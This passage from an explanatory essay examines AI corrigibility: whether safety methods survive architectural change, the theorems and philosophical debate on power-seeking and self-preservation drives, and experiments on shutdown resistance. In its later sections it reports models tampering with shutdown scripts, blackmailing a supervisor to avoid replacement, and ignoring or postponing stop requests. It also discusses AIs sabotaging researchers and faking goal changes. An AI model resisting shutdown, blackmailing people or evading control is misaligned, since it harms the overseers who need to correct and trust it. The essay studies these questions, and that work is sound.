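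### The case for continuity

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, depends on the assumption that the current paradigm will remain the main way of making AI more capable for the foreseeable future. The paper gives six reasons for expecting this. More computing power, more data and better algorithms have driven past progress; these inputs can plausibly keep growing at recent rates until about 2030; and further growth should keep producing more capable systems. Any rival paradigm would start with less money and expertise, would attract less investment while present methods work, and has yet to show similar promise.

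The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. Shah and colleagues cite a study that found no technical barrier to a run in 2030 with 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's. They concede that rising costs could make cheaper alternatives more attractive. They say a slowdown would do little harm to their plan, because dangerous capabilities would arrive late or not at all. But they say a new paradigm would make many of their methods unsuitable and force them to reconsider the whole approach.

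However, they define the current paradigm very broadly, as anything that uses growing amounts of computation and data for learning and search, including the game-playing systems that DeepMind trained by reinforcement learning. They exclude, for example, systems that hardly learn and computer emulations of particular people. Byrnes's brain-like AI would be a large learning algorithm, so it might well count as part of the paradigm. Their assumption could therefore be true even if a method that depends on human text stopped working.

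Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, disputes how much would be lost. In a reply to *Foom & Doom 2*, he accepts that aligning language models can be very different from aligning game-playing systems such as DeepMind's MuZero. But he expects most of the techniques he works with to carry over, including human feedback, studying a network's internal workings, and control (limiting the harm an uncooperative system can do). He also thinks developers would probably use a language model as one component of the new system.

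Byrnes's case is stronger on human feedback. Developers apply it lightly, because a language model trained too hard on a learned reward starts to exploit errors in that reward and produce nonsense, such as the word "bean" over and over. A brain-like system would need strong reinforcement to learn anything, and it might form effective plans that exploit the same errors. Greenblatt's case is stronger on control, since restrictions on what a system can access work the same way however the system was trained.

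In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) argues that even people who expect a new paradigm should not expect a long wait. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. In one common form, a period that has lasted nine years has a 9/(9 + *s*) chance of lasting another *s* years. The transformer, the network design behind language models, is nine years old, so the rule gives a one-in-four chance (1 − 9/12) that something equally important will replace it within three years.

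Alexander adds that companies will seriously try new designs only when language models stop improving, so progress would continue from about the same level. That may be a good way to forecast capability, but it is less reassuring about safety, because test scores could rise smoothly through a change in design that made the old safety methods useless.

### Can language models learn as they work?

Much of the disagreement concerns whether a language model can go on learning after training. In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes imagines a model trained without any linear algebra and then given textbooks on the subject. He predicts that it would fail to develop the subject further. In his view, the model's weights stay the same, so it has to make sense of the books again each time it produces a word. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding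 matrices, and there are more such steps than the network has layers to carry them out. Notes wouldn't help, because the model would find them as unintelligible as the textbooks.

One commenter replied that a model could write explanations suited to its own way of reading, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to notice when an explanation had failed. Another mentioned methods that convert what a model has just read into small changes to its weights. Several people at the leading companies are optimistic too. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the problem is easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

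Nobody in the discussion knew of an experiment like the one Byrnes imagines, but the progress of language-model agents is indirect evidence. Transformer wrote in its article on alternatives to language models that current models can carry out many long, complicated tasks without human oversight, though they are often unreliable on tasks with many steps. It also found little hard evidence that scaling would soon stop working. This favours the view that superintelligent systems will be built like present ones, but agents can complete long tasks with skills they already have, so Byrnes could still be right about linear algebra.

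If developers solve continual learning for language models, those models will gain one of the features that made Byrnes worry about brain-like AI, perhaps through an update to a familiar product. Shah and colleagues postponed work on the risk of "goal drift", in which a system's goals change as it learns during use. They did so partly because reasoning during use seemed far too weak to cause it. Continual learning would weaken that reason.

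### Superintelligence without a single agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether superintelligence has to be an agent. He describes a large collection of AI services, each performing some kind of task. A translation service, for example, could be better than any human translator and know a great deal about the world without having plans of its own. Because developing new services is also a service, the collection could eventually do almost anything people asked for, with agents as one product among many. AI research could also speed up through specialised tools that improve other tools under human guidance.

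This would make some kinds of correction much easier. Suppose one service designs bridges, another looks for faults, a third estimates costs, and an engineer chooses among the designs. If the engineer replaces the design service, the other services have no reason to resist. The design service also has no reason to resist if it was trained only to make each design good.

But a company could connect a planning service to services that write programs and buy equipment, and run them in a loop until profits rise. The loop would have an aim that none of its parts had, and it might produce plans for avoiding interruption. Drexler accepts that researchers need to study how to avoid such agent-like behaviour. He also warns that powerful services would make dangerous agents easier to build.

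Drexler argued that general agents offer no compelling advantage over services. Market developments since 2019 have mostly counted against his argument, as companies sell general models for translation, programming and much else, and increasingly let them act as agents. His model still shows that very high capability does not logically require one agent with one goal.

### What each method depends on

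"Architecture" covers several things that can change separately. The learning algorithm may change, such as from imitating text to learning by trial and error. A system may represent its goals differently, as a written function, a learned estimate of value or a set of habits. Engineers may divide the system into components differently. The task may also create new incentives, such as when a model that used to answer questions starts managing a year-long project.

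Much depends on which of these changes, as three kinds of method illustrate. The first uses a controller, like Firt's, to check a solver's proposals. The second trains a language model to defer. The third modifies the reward, as Hudson does, to value each action as though the agent had refused all updates.

| What changes | Controller | Trained deference | Modified reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | Works if it can still understand the proposals | Fails if it relied on habits learned from human text | Works if the system still learns from reward |
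| Representation of goals | Works, because it checks proposals and not motives | Fails if the system defers only as a means to something else | Fails if the system learns a goal other than the reward |
| Division into components | Fails if the solver can act without approval | Fails if a component without the habit takes the decisions | Fails if a component with an ordinary reward takes the decisions |
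| Incentives created by the task | Works until harmful proposals become too many or too subtle | Fails if later training rewards avoiding interruption | Works if the reward's predictions remain accurate |

The controller depends least on how the solver learned. An engineer could replace a language model with a brain-like solver and keep the rule against touching the shutdown button. Continual learning would cause more trouble, because after six months the solver might base its proposals on knowledge the controller lacked.

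Trained deference is the approach most vulnerable to a change in learning algorithm. Even if it survived that change, it might not survive continual learning. Suppose deference has a 99.9 percent chance of surviving each week of work, and nobody retrains the system. The chance that it lasts five years, or 260 weeks, is about 77 percent. If the weekly chance is 99 percent, the five-year chance falls to about 7 percent. A developer who tests the system only before release would see almost no difference between these two cases.

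A modified reward might matter more in a brain-like system than in a language model, because reward would shape everything the system did. Byrnes expects the programmers of such a system to find the reward function left blank in the code, and Hudson's transformation could fill part of it. However, the system would choose plans by a learned estimate of the reward, and the actual reward would correct errors in that estimate only after the system had acted. That is soon enough for ordinary actions, but too late if the system has already copied itself to an outside computer.

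### How far the objection reaches

Researchers who take the comprehensive approach also make assumptions about what later systems will be like when they prove results about a particular formal agent. Holtman's layer, for example, could fail in a system that reorganised its concepts as it learned. In Drexler's model, a theorem about utility maximisers could describe every service in a collection but not the collection as a whole. Formal descriptions do make these assumptions clearer and therefore easier to check.

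Byrnes himself doubts the common assumption that a superintelligence would care only about final results. In the discussion of *Foom & Doom 2*, he contrasts two AI systems. One wants a certain person to end up with power, and might lock him up somewhere safe while it gathers power on his behalf. The other wants him to hold power continuously, and would presumably let him correct it. Proofs about agents that care only about final results would not cover the second system, so a new architecture could also make corrigibility easier than those proofs suggest.

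Even if superintelligent systems are built like present ones, present solutions might not work on them. Byrnes expects that if language models reach general intelligence, they will do so through much more reinforcement learning and some form of continual learning, which would remove his main reasons for trusting present models. Shah and colleagues are more hopeful, but they too think an overseer might manage a moderately more capable system and still fail with a superintelligence.

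A rough calculation shows how much of the doubt comes from architecture. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, puts the chance that general AI still needs one or two big ideas at about 50 percent, according to Transformer. Suppose a present method has a 40 percent chance of working for superintelligence if no such idea is needed, and a 10 percent chance if one is. Its overall chance is

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25.

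Even if the architecture were certain to stay the same, this would rise only to 40 percent. The 40 and 10 are invented, but anyone who takes MIRI's argument seriously will think that greater capability is a large risk to a method even when the architecture does not change. The objection from architecture is a good reason not to rely on a single method, and to prefer methods whose requirements engineers can check in a new system, but it does not show that near-term work is wasted.

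Incentives can also change while the architecture stays the same. A model that answers one question doesn't need to be running the next day to do its task. But if a company has the same model manage a business for a year and trains later versions on the profits, staying in operation helps the model do its task throughout the year.

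## Do the arguments about AI drives carry over?

According to the theory of AI drives, almost every agent with a goal has reason to stay in operation. If the theory holds for superintelligence, people who take the comprehensive approach have reason to expect a superintelligent agent to resist correction, even if they don't know how it works or what its final goals are.

### From a useful means to a prediction

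In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, in print 2008), Omohundro expects sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have certain drives, by which he means tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He argues that goal-seeking systems will try to model and improve themselves, and that self-improving systems will then clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions.

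The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls it the instrumental convergence thesis: agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. His examples are survival, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Applied to shutdown, the argument runs as follows:

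1. The agent has a goal that extends into the future.
2. For a wide range of such goals and situations, the agent is more likely to succeed if it keeps running.
3. An intelligent agent will recognise this.
4. Therefore the agent will probably try to keep running.
5. Shutdown would stop it from running, so the agent will probably resist shutdown.

The step from 3 to 4 needs the most defence. The premises establish that self-preservation would help the agent, but the conclusion is that the agent will pursue it. Bostrom makes this step with the single word "implying" in his wording of the thesis. But an agent can have a reason to do something and a stronger reason not to. For example, almost everyone could use more money, but most people have stronger reasons not to rob a bank.

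Bostrom qualifies the claim that AI agents will try to survive. An agent that can copy itself may care little about any particular copy, so he considers preserving final goals more fundamental than survival. This has mixed implications for corrigibility, because an agent with many copies might let its operators switch one off but still resist a change to the goal that all the copies share.

The phrase "unless explicitly counteracted" also makes Omohundro's claim hard to test. If a system accepts shutdown, a defender can reply that its developers must have counteracted the drive. The claim still works as a warning about what happens by default, but it doesn't indicate how much effort is needed to counteract the drive.

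### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alex Turner, who criticised Holtman's safety layer, tried with several co-authors to replace the informal argument with a proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). In a small example of the main idea, an agent can reach any one of ten outcomes and then stays there permanently. One outcome is shutdown, and the agent keeps running in the other nine. If the reward for each outcome is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward. An agent that always chooses the best outcome therefore has a 90% chance of avoiding shutdown.

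The proof also works without drawing rewards at random. Turner and colleagues take any fixed list of rewards and consider every way of assigning it to the outcomes. If the ten rewards are all different, one-tenth of the assignments give shutdown the highest reward. In general, they prove that for most assignments, an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run will not end up in any particular one of these outcomes. A shut-down agent cannot leave that state, so such agents tend to avoid being shut down. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, the player can reach thousands of outcomes by staying alive, and most reward functions favour staying alive even though they are very different from the game's actual score.

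"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measures it by the best result an agent can get, averaged over many reward functions. If each outcome's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in shutdown gets 0.5 on average, while an agent that can still choose among nine other outcomes gets 0.9.

The result depends on how much the agent values future rewards. Suppose all nine outcomes lie behind one door, and the agent cares only about its next reward. It then compares the reward for shutting down with the reward for stepping through the door, and shutdown is best half the time. This gives some support to designs such as Hudson's, in which the agent pursues only immediate reward.

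The answer also depends on how one counts outcomes. An agent may care about the world after its own shutdown, so being switched off with its factory finished and being switched off with the factory half built can be different outcomes to it. If there are nine shutdown outcomes and nine in which it keeps running, a shutdown comes first in half of the possible ways to rank them.

"Most" refers to a count of reward functions, not to the probability that developers will choose them. Suppose the designers of the ten-outcome agent add a bonus of 1 to the reward for shutdown, while the other rewards stay between 0 and 1. Shutdown is then always best. The theorem remains true because nine-tenths of the ways to reassign those rewards put the bonus on a different outcome, but nobody intends to build those agents. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward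 function, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage bad power-seeking. The shutdown bonus illustrates the difficulty, because an agent that always prefers shutdown does no work.

Their theorems cover only optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, relax the first of these limits. They study decision procedures that are "retargetable", which roughly means that a change of goal can redirect them from one set of options to another. Take a clumsy agent that finds the best of the ten outcomes 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks at random. It ends up shut down in

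0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1

of all cases, the same as the perfect agent.

That makes the result more general but less alarming than it first looks. An agent that picked at random would also avoid shutdown nine times in ten, because nine of its ten options are something else. The capable agent is dangerous because it will accept losses and overcome obstacles to get the outcome it prefers, and the number of outcomes does not measure how far it will go.

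### Krakovna and Kramar's extension to trained agents

Developers do not pick reward functions at random, and a trained agent may not pursue the reward they used in training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to address both problems. They assume that training gives the agent some goal, which they treat as the agent's own reward function. Everything the agent did by the end of training must be optimal for this goal, but the goal need not be the one the developers intended.

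The video game CoinRun illustrates how the two can differ. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour perfectly fit both a goal of reaching the coin and a goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then imagine an agent in a new situation, from which it can reach none of the situations it met in training. It can shut down or carry on. The proof has four steps:

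1. Take any training-compatible goal for which shutdown is the best choice here.
2. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state that the agent can visit again and again. Training never involved either state, so the new goal fits the training behaviour as well as the old one did.
3. The agent would collect the shutdown reward only once, but it can collect the swapped reward repeatedly. If it is patient enough, it now prefers to carry on.
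4. With *n* such states there are *n* different swaps. So for every goal that favours shutdown, at least *n* goals favour avoiding it.

At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown. With nine states, this bound is nine in ten, as in the earlier case.

Patience matters in step 3. Say the agent would first reach the state on its third step and then stay there. If it discounts reward by 10 percent a step, all those visits together are worth

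0.9² ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 8.1

times a single reward on its first step. If it discounts by 50 percent a step, they are worth only 0.5 times as much, and the swap might not change its choice.

Krakovna and Kramar turn a share of goals into a probability by assuming that training is equally likely to produce any of the compatible goals. They list this among their simplifying assumptions and ask for research on how likely it is to hold. They also assume that rewards are never negative. If the agent received a negative reward at every step it ran, shutting down could give it a higher total reward than continuing.

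### Does training leave every goal equally likely?

Thorstad thinks the equal-likelihood assumption is implausible. He imagines that you come across an unattended pet albino snake for the first time. You walk away because you have learned not to steal, and it makes little difference that you could also kill the snake or use it to scare children. On Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, each further option would make an artificial agent less likely to walk away. Thorstad points out that present systems learn general concepts, such as theft, and apply them to new cases fairly reliably. They could do the same with requests to shut down.

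This objection shows that the assumption does not describe present systems. Training affects what a language model does in situations that were not in its training. But understanding theft is not enough, because someone who has learned only to avoid getting caught may take the snake when its owner is away.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason why training might favour misaligned goals. If a system with such goals behaved well only to avoid penalties, it would still earn high reward, and training would reinforce those goals. This remains a hypothesis about future systems, but it doesn't depend on all goals being equally likely.

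So the useful question is how strongly training favours deference over the alternatives. Suppose one goal leads the agent to accept shutdown and nine lead it to carry on, and training makes the deferential goal *w* times as likely as each of the others. The chance that the agent accepts shutdown is *w*/(*w* + 9):

| How much training favours the deferential goal (*w*) | Chance of accepting shutdown |
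|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 81 | 90% |
| 891 | 99% |

Krakovna and Kramar's result is the first row. Thorstad's examples suggest that the real value of *w* is well above 1, but nobody knows whether it is closer to 9 or 891, or whether it would stay the same for a much more capable system.

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, is similarly cautious about what the theorems establish. According to the paper, it is an open empirical question whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable at all. It adds that Turner has since argued that trained systems do not generally try to maximise reward, which is a reason for caution about applying his theorems to them.

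### Agents with several goals, or none

In the informal argument, the agent usually has one goal. Thorstad objects that an agent may have many, including respect for people's preferences and well-being, and that some of these goals may conflict with self-preservation. Even if survival helps with one goal, it might not help with all of them taken together. Defenders of the argument therefore have to say which goals an agent will have and how it will weigh them.

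The earlier shutdown calculation illustrates this. An agent with a task worth 10 expected a value of 5 from leaving the shutdown button alone and 9 from disabling it. If the agent also cares about its operators' wishes, and disabling the button against their will reduces the value by 8, then disabling it is worth only 1. The agent therefore leaves the button alone, which is still worth 5.

But this protection fails when the task is valuable enough. If the task is worth *V*, leaving the button alone yields *V*/2 and disabling it yields *V* − 9, so the agent disables the button when *V* is above 18. An agent that respects people's wishes in ordinary work might override them when it thinks the stakes are high. Thorstad's objection shows that resistance does not follow from convergence alone, but developers would still have to make the second goal strong enough for every task the agent might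 face.

He adds that an argument for existential risk works only if agents would resist shutdown even when their actions would lead to catastrophe, and that a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals an agent might have. For example, a system that runs a delivery company needs customers. Bostrom's hypothetical agent that only wants to calculate the decimals of pi does not need anyone. It might cooperate with people for a long time, but he expects it to turn on them as soon as it thinks destroying them would lead to more decimals. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether, and how much, trained systems will value anything that depends on people.

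An agent might also not maximise anything. One argument for expecting advanced systems to act as maximisers is that other agents could exploit them if they did not. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for each swap. A trader can sell it all three swaps, leaving it with what it started with and $3 poorer, and then repeat the cycle. On this argument, training or competition should remove such weaknesses until only agents that maximise expected utility are left.

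Adam Bales's 2025 article *Will AI avoid exploitation?* argues that this reasoning fails. An agent could escape the trader by refusing to buy back what it has just sold, without becoming a maximiser in the rest of its behaviour. Bostrom similarly concedes that an agent loses little by having inconsistent beliefs if it does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker. The power-seeking theorems mostly do not cover agents that act on habits and rules rather than by ranking outcomes.

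That gap is smaller for some systems than for others. A company that trains an AI to run a business will reward it for results, and the AI has to find ways around obstacles to be useful. It could come close enough to maximising profit that it would resist an interruption, even if its preferences about everything else were inconsistent.

### Is power useful for almost any goal?

Several philosophers question instrumental convergence itself, even for agents that do maximise. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, summarises one of them, Dmitri Gallow, as accepting that some instrumental goals are convergent but not that power is one of them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow does accept that keeping one's present desires is a convergent goal. An agent that protects its desires has a reason to resist correction, so his scepticism is less reassuring about corrigibility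 than about takeover.

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that a rational agent need not preserve its goals. On their account, instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so giving it up does not violate this requirement.

One reply to the timing problem is that the agent decides whether to change its goal while it still has the old one. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the example of a paperclip-making AI that would judge a switch to thumbtacks by how many paperclips would result. This seems right for an agent that chooses by predicting results. But the timing problem still shows that an agent could drop a goal without reasoning incorrectly, so greater intelligence alone would not make it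 keep the goal.

Nathaniel Sharadin argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that the leading accounts do not support its frightening conclusions. Whether an agent's survival promotes its goal can depend on what survival is compared with. Suppose an agent has a 90 percent chance of finishing its task if it keeps running. If nobody would take over after its shutdown, survival raises the chance of success from 0 to 90 percent. If its operators would replace it with a better system that would succeed 95 percent of the time, survival lowers the chance from 95 to 90 percent. An agent that cares only about the task getting done then has a reason to accept shutdown.

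Tarsney argues that the claim about power contains what he calls an element of truth. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility and whose final goals are drawn at random, without favouring any outcome. For such an agent, he finds that power is a convergent goal under several definitions, though to different degrees. But he proves that no convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face.

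For example, suppose an agent can either take a guaranteed choice between two outcomes or gamble. If it gambles, it has a 50% chance of getting to choose from ten outcomes, and otherwise it gets one fixed outcome. If it wants one rare thing that is not among the two, it will probably gamble. If it mainly wants to avoid one particular disaster, it may take the guaranteed choice. Someone who does not know the agent's goals can't predict which it will do.

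The prediction becomes easier when one option includes everything the others offer. An agent that could bring about any outcome would have no reason, whatever its final goals, to prefer a smaller set, unless having that power was itself a disadvantage. Likewise, if the agent in the ten-outcome case can keep running and still shut itself down later, delaying shutdown is at least as good for every goal, as long as the delay itself has no disadvantage.

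Tarsney therefore thinks convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. On this view, the argument from drives is weak for a system with few opportunities to gain power and stronger for a superintelligence. He does not endorse the whole case for catastrophe, partly because he thinks it is unclear whether developers will find it hard to train such tendencies out.

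### Would an AI want to improve itself or keep its goals?

Self-improvement is one of the drives on Omohundro's list, but the law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI might avoid it for the same reasons that people have to fear AI. He imagines an AI that its developers rewarded for making paperclips but that learned to value bending metal into shape. If it builds a more capable version of itself, the new version might discover that casting the metal is more efficient and learn to value casting. The new version would then be a powerful rival to the first. Copying the original reward function would not help, because it does not contain the first AI's real goal, which is spread across billions of numbers that neither people nor the AI knows how to read.

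Whether and when an AI improves itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning an improved version with its own goals. An AI that can align improved versions before it recognises any danger will improve itself without stopping, while one that recognises the danger first will wait until it has solved alignment.

Salib thinks AIs will first be able to recognize the danger of self-improvement, then to improve themselves, and then to solve alignment. Most people can understand the danger, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time when AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment turned out to be easier than self-improvement, an AI would have less reason to wait, but people would probably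 be able to solve alignment soon too.

The prediction assumes that waiting would neither put the AI in danger nor make it miss an opportunity. Suppose the AI now has a 50 percent chance of achieving its goals, and an improved version would have a 90 percent chance if it kept those goals and no chance if it didn't. The AI should improve itself only if the chance of keeping its goals is above about 56 percent. But a weak AI that expects to fail anyway has good reason to take a much larger risk. If its present chance of success is only 5 percent, perhaps because its developers are about to replace it, a 6 percent chance of keeping its goals is enough.

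In Salib's argument, an AI avoids self-improvement because it wants to survive and keep its goals. Salib accepts that the same motives would make it oppose improvements by its developers. He suggests that several AI systems might cooperate to stop human progress on AI by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code and damaging their hardware. He counts this as protection against superintelligence, but it would also be a serious failure of corrigibility, since the systems would be sabotaging the people responsible for them.

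Goal preservation has exceptions too. According to Miller and colleagues, Omohundro himself named three reasons an agent may change its utility function: it may prefer to have a certain kind, its present one may take a lot of resources to store, or the change may influence other agents. Miller and colleagues develop the third reason with the example of a paperclip-making AI whose programmers are thinking of turning it off. The AI changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes, because it expects to make more paperclips that way.

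Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paperclips would make 100 if it kept that goal and survived, but there is an 80 percent chance that its programmers would switch it off before it made any. Keeping the goal would yield 20 paperclips on average. If visibly changing its goal removed the danger and the AI would still make 50 paperclips, its original goal would favor the change. Once nobody could switch it off, keeping the goal would yield 100 paperclips, and the AI would no longer have this reason to change.

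This kind of compromise works only if other agents matter to the AI and can at least partly observe its utility function. People can meet both conditions with a weak system if they find ways to read its goals. An AI might also only pretend to change. Miller and colleagues' fictional AI rejects that plan because it would probably get caught, but a much more capable system might judge the risk differently.

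### A theorem, a regularity and a forecast

Three different claims about drives might carry over to superintelligence, and they need different evidence.

The theorems are about ideal agents and hold at any level of intelligence, so they would apply to a superintelligence that met all their assumptions. This includes Thornley's theorem, which starts from an agent's preference about being shut down instead of counting possible goals. But a proof cannot show that a real system meets the theorem's assumptions.

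A regularity is a pattern in how present systems behave, such as resisting shutdown under certain instructions. It holds for real systems, whatever their internal workings, but it could disappear when developers change the training or the system becomes more capable. An experiment can show that a system resists shutdown without showing that a drive causes it. The system might instead have misunderstood an instruction or copied something from its training text.

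Some further premises are needed to forecast that superintelligent systems will probably resist shutdown unless someone prevents it. An argument from the theorems needs premises about the goals that training produces, and an argument from present behaviour needs a reason to think that the cause of that behaviour will persist. The two kinds of evidence can support each other. For example, researchers might find that systems resist shutdown more as they plan further ahead, as the theorems would suggest.

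Suppose someone gives a 20 percent chance that the theorems' assumptions will roughly describe a future system, in which case it has a 90 percent chance of resisting shutdown. If the assumptions don't describe it, the chance is 10 percent. The forecast is then

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

The numbers are only an illustration. Even someone who accepts most of the philosophers' criticisms could put the chance of resistance at about one in four. That is far below 90 percent but still very high for a system that might be able to defeat its makers.

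### What doubt about drives does to safety designs

If it is unclear what trained systems will want, people have less reason to expect that a method that works now will fail because of a hidden drive, which weakens MIRI's argument. But people also have less reason to trust any design that depends on predicting an agent's motives.

Conitzer's safety valve, for example, assumes that an AI whose main goal is to be shut down will use any dangerous new ability to reach the shutdown button. This applies the convergence argument, that an AI will take whatever means serve its goal, to an unusual goal. If trained systems do not reliably pursue their main goal, a capable one might leave the weak sandbox and never press the button. The robot in the off-switch game waits for its human because waiting has the highest expected value, so it may not wait if it does not reason that way. Thornley and Hudson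 also rely on agents consistently following particular preferences or rewards.

Someone who dismisses self-preservation as speculation cannot consistently rely on Salib's prediction that AI systems will refuse to improve themselves, because that prediction uses the same premises as the argument for self-preservation.

Firt's controller depends less on the solver's motives. If engineers cut off every route from the solver to the shutdown button, the solver cannot press or disable it, whether its goals favor survival, shutdown or neither. Engineers still need some idea of what a solver might try to decide which routes to look for. For a system of limited ability, they can include routes that it has no apparent reason to use. That becomes harder with a superintelligence, which could find routes nobody had thought of, so engineers would depend more on its having no reason to use them.

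## What tests on present models show about later ones

Experiments can partly answer whether trained systems have a reason to resist shutdown. Since 2025, researchers have given language models many opportunities to avoid being switched off or replaced, and the models have resisted at rates from almost zero to almost 100 percent. Much of that variation comes from how researchers set up the tests, so those details matter for any forecast about superintelligence.

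### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems, running a small program to get each new one. Partway through, a message told the models that requesting the next problem would start a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems, for example by tampering with the script.

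According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when told clearly to allow the shutdown even if it interrupted the task, and 2 percent of the time when told that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

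Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, suspected in 2025 that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. A model cannot both finish the problems and allow a shutdown halfway through. As Thorstad reports, they took the strengthened instruction and also told three leading models how to shut themselves down, which was to keep asking for the next task. Resistance disappeared completely, even when the researchers told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which is where a survival instinct should have been strongest. The models also complied every time when the shutdown came only after they had handed in their answers.

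The two groups largely agree about why the models resisted, since the title of Schlatter's paper points to the unfinished task as the cause. It is harder to say how worrying that cause is. A model might have no lasting wish to survive and still infer, in each new task, that it cannot finish once it is off. Someone who accepts the theory of AI drives can reply that the theory predicts resistance will arise in this way. Such a model could resist as often as one that valued survival for its own sake.

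The two kinds of model would need different remedies, though. If the goal comes from the prompt, the prompt can also include a rule that shutdown comes first, and most models obey that rule when it is clear. Editing the prompt would be much less reliable against a goal the model acquired in training. Even for goals that come from the prompt, somebody has to foresee the conflict, because an instruction to allow shutdown does not stop a model from finding some other unwelcome way to get its task done.

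### Blackmail, and training against it

In the best-known scenario from Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025), a model reads a fictional company's emails and learns that a supervisor plans to shut it down at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. VentureBeat reported blackmail rates of 65 to 96 percent for leading models from major companies. The researchers tested 16 models. According to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, models from every developer at least sometimes turned to blackmail or leaks when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

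Confused instructions explain the blackmail less well, because an instruction to do a job is not an instruction to blackmail someone. In one variant, the researchers gave the model no particular goal and told it that its replacement would have the same priorities, yet most models still resorted to blackmail. Of the results in these experiments, this is the hardest to explain as an attempt to finish a task. But the researchers could not tell whether the models wanted to survive, reasoned badly about the company's interests or distrusted the set-up. The scenario is also very contrived, since the emails give the model a secret, a deadline and almost no other way to avoid being replaced.

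In *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic later considered two explanations for this behaviour in its own models. Later training might have rewarded it by accident, or it might have come from the first stage of training, on text, and survived because later training did too little to discourage it. Anthropic now thinks the second explanation is largely right. At the time of Claude 4, most of its alignment training was ordinary chat in which the model didn't use tools. If that explanation is correct, the blackmail may have come more from the human writing the model had learned from than from any calculation that survival would be useful.

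Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a blackmail rate of zero on this test. Anthropic's experiments on how to achieve this are more informative than the result. Training a model on examples of good behaviour in situations very similar to the test reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When Anthropic rewrote the same examples so that the responses also discussed the model's values, the rate fell to 3 percent. A third set of examples worked equally well with 1/28 as much data, even though in those examples the model only advised a user facing an ethical dilemma.

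This result supports the modest approach, because training in one kind of situation improved behaviour in a quite different one. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AI also reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. Developers can evidently do more than suppress particular responses, at least in present models.

### Stop requests in ordinary programming work

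The *ShutdownMod* tests, which insert stop requests into recorded programming jobs, are less dramatic and closer to ordinary use. Biyani and colleagues ran 63,000 tests across seven models, using 150 jobs and sessions, six wordings of the request and ten positions in each recording. Failure rates were low overall but much higher in some cases. Qwen 3.8 27B, for example, failed to comply with 18.2 percent of plain requests to stop in real developers' sessions.

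The models' explanations mostly concern the job or the request. In the real sessions, the models stated that the task came first in about 26 percent of the failures and claimed that the request looked suspicious in about 21 percent. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, once wrote, after a warning about its computing budget, that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In another case it confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine, then asked for a postponement because it had finished its work but not yet submitted it.

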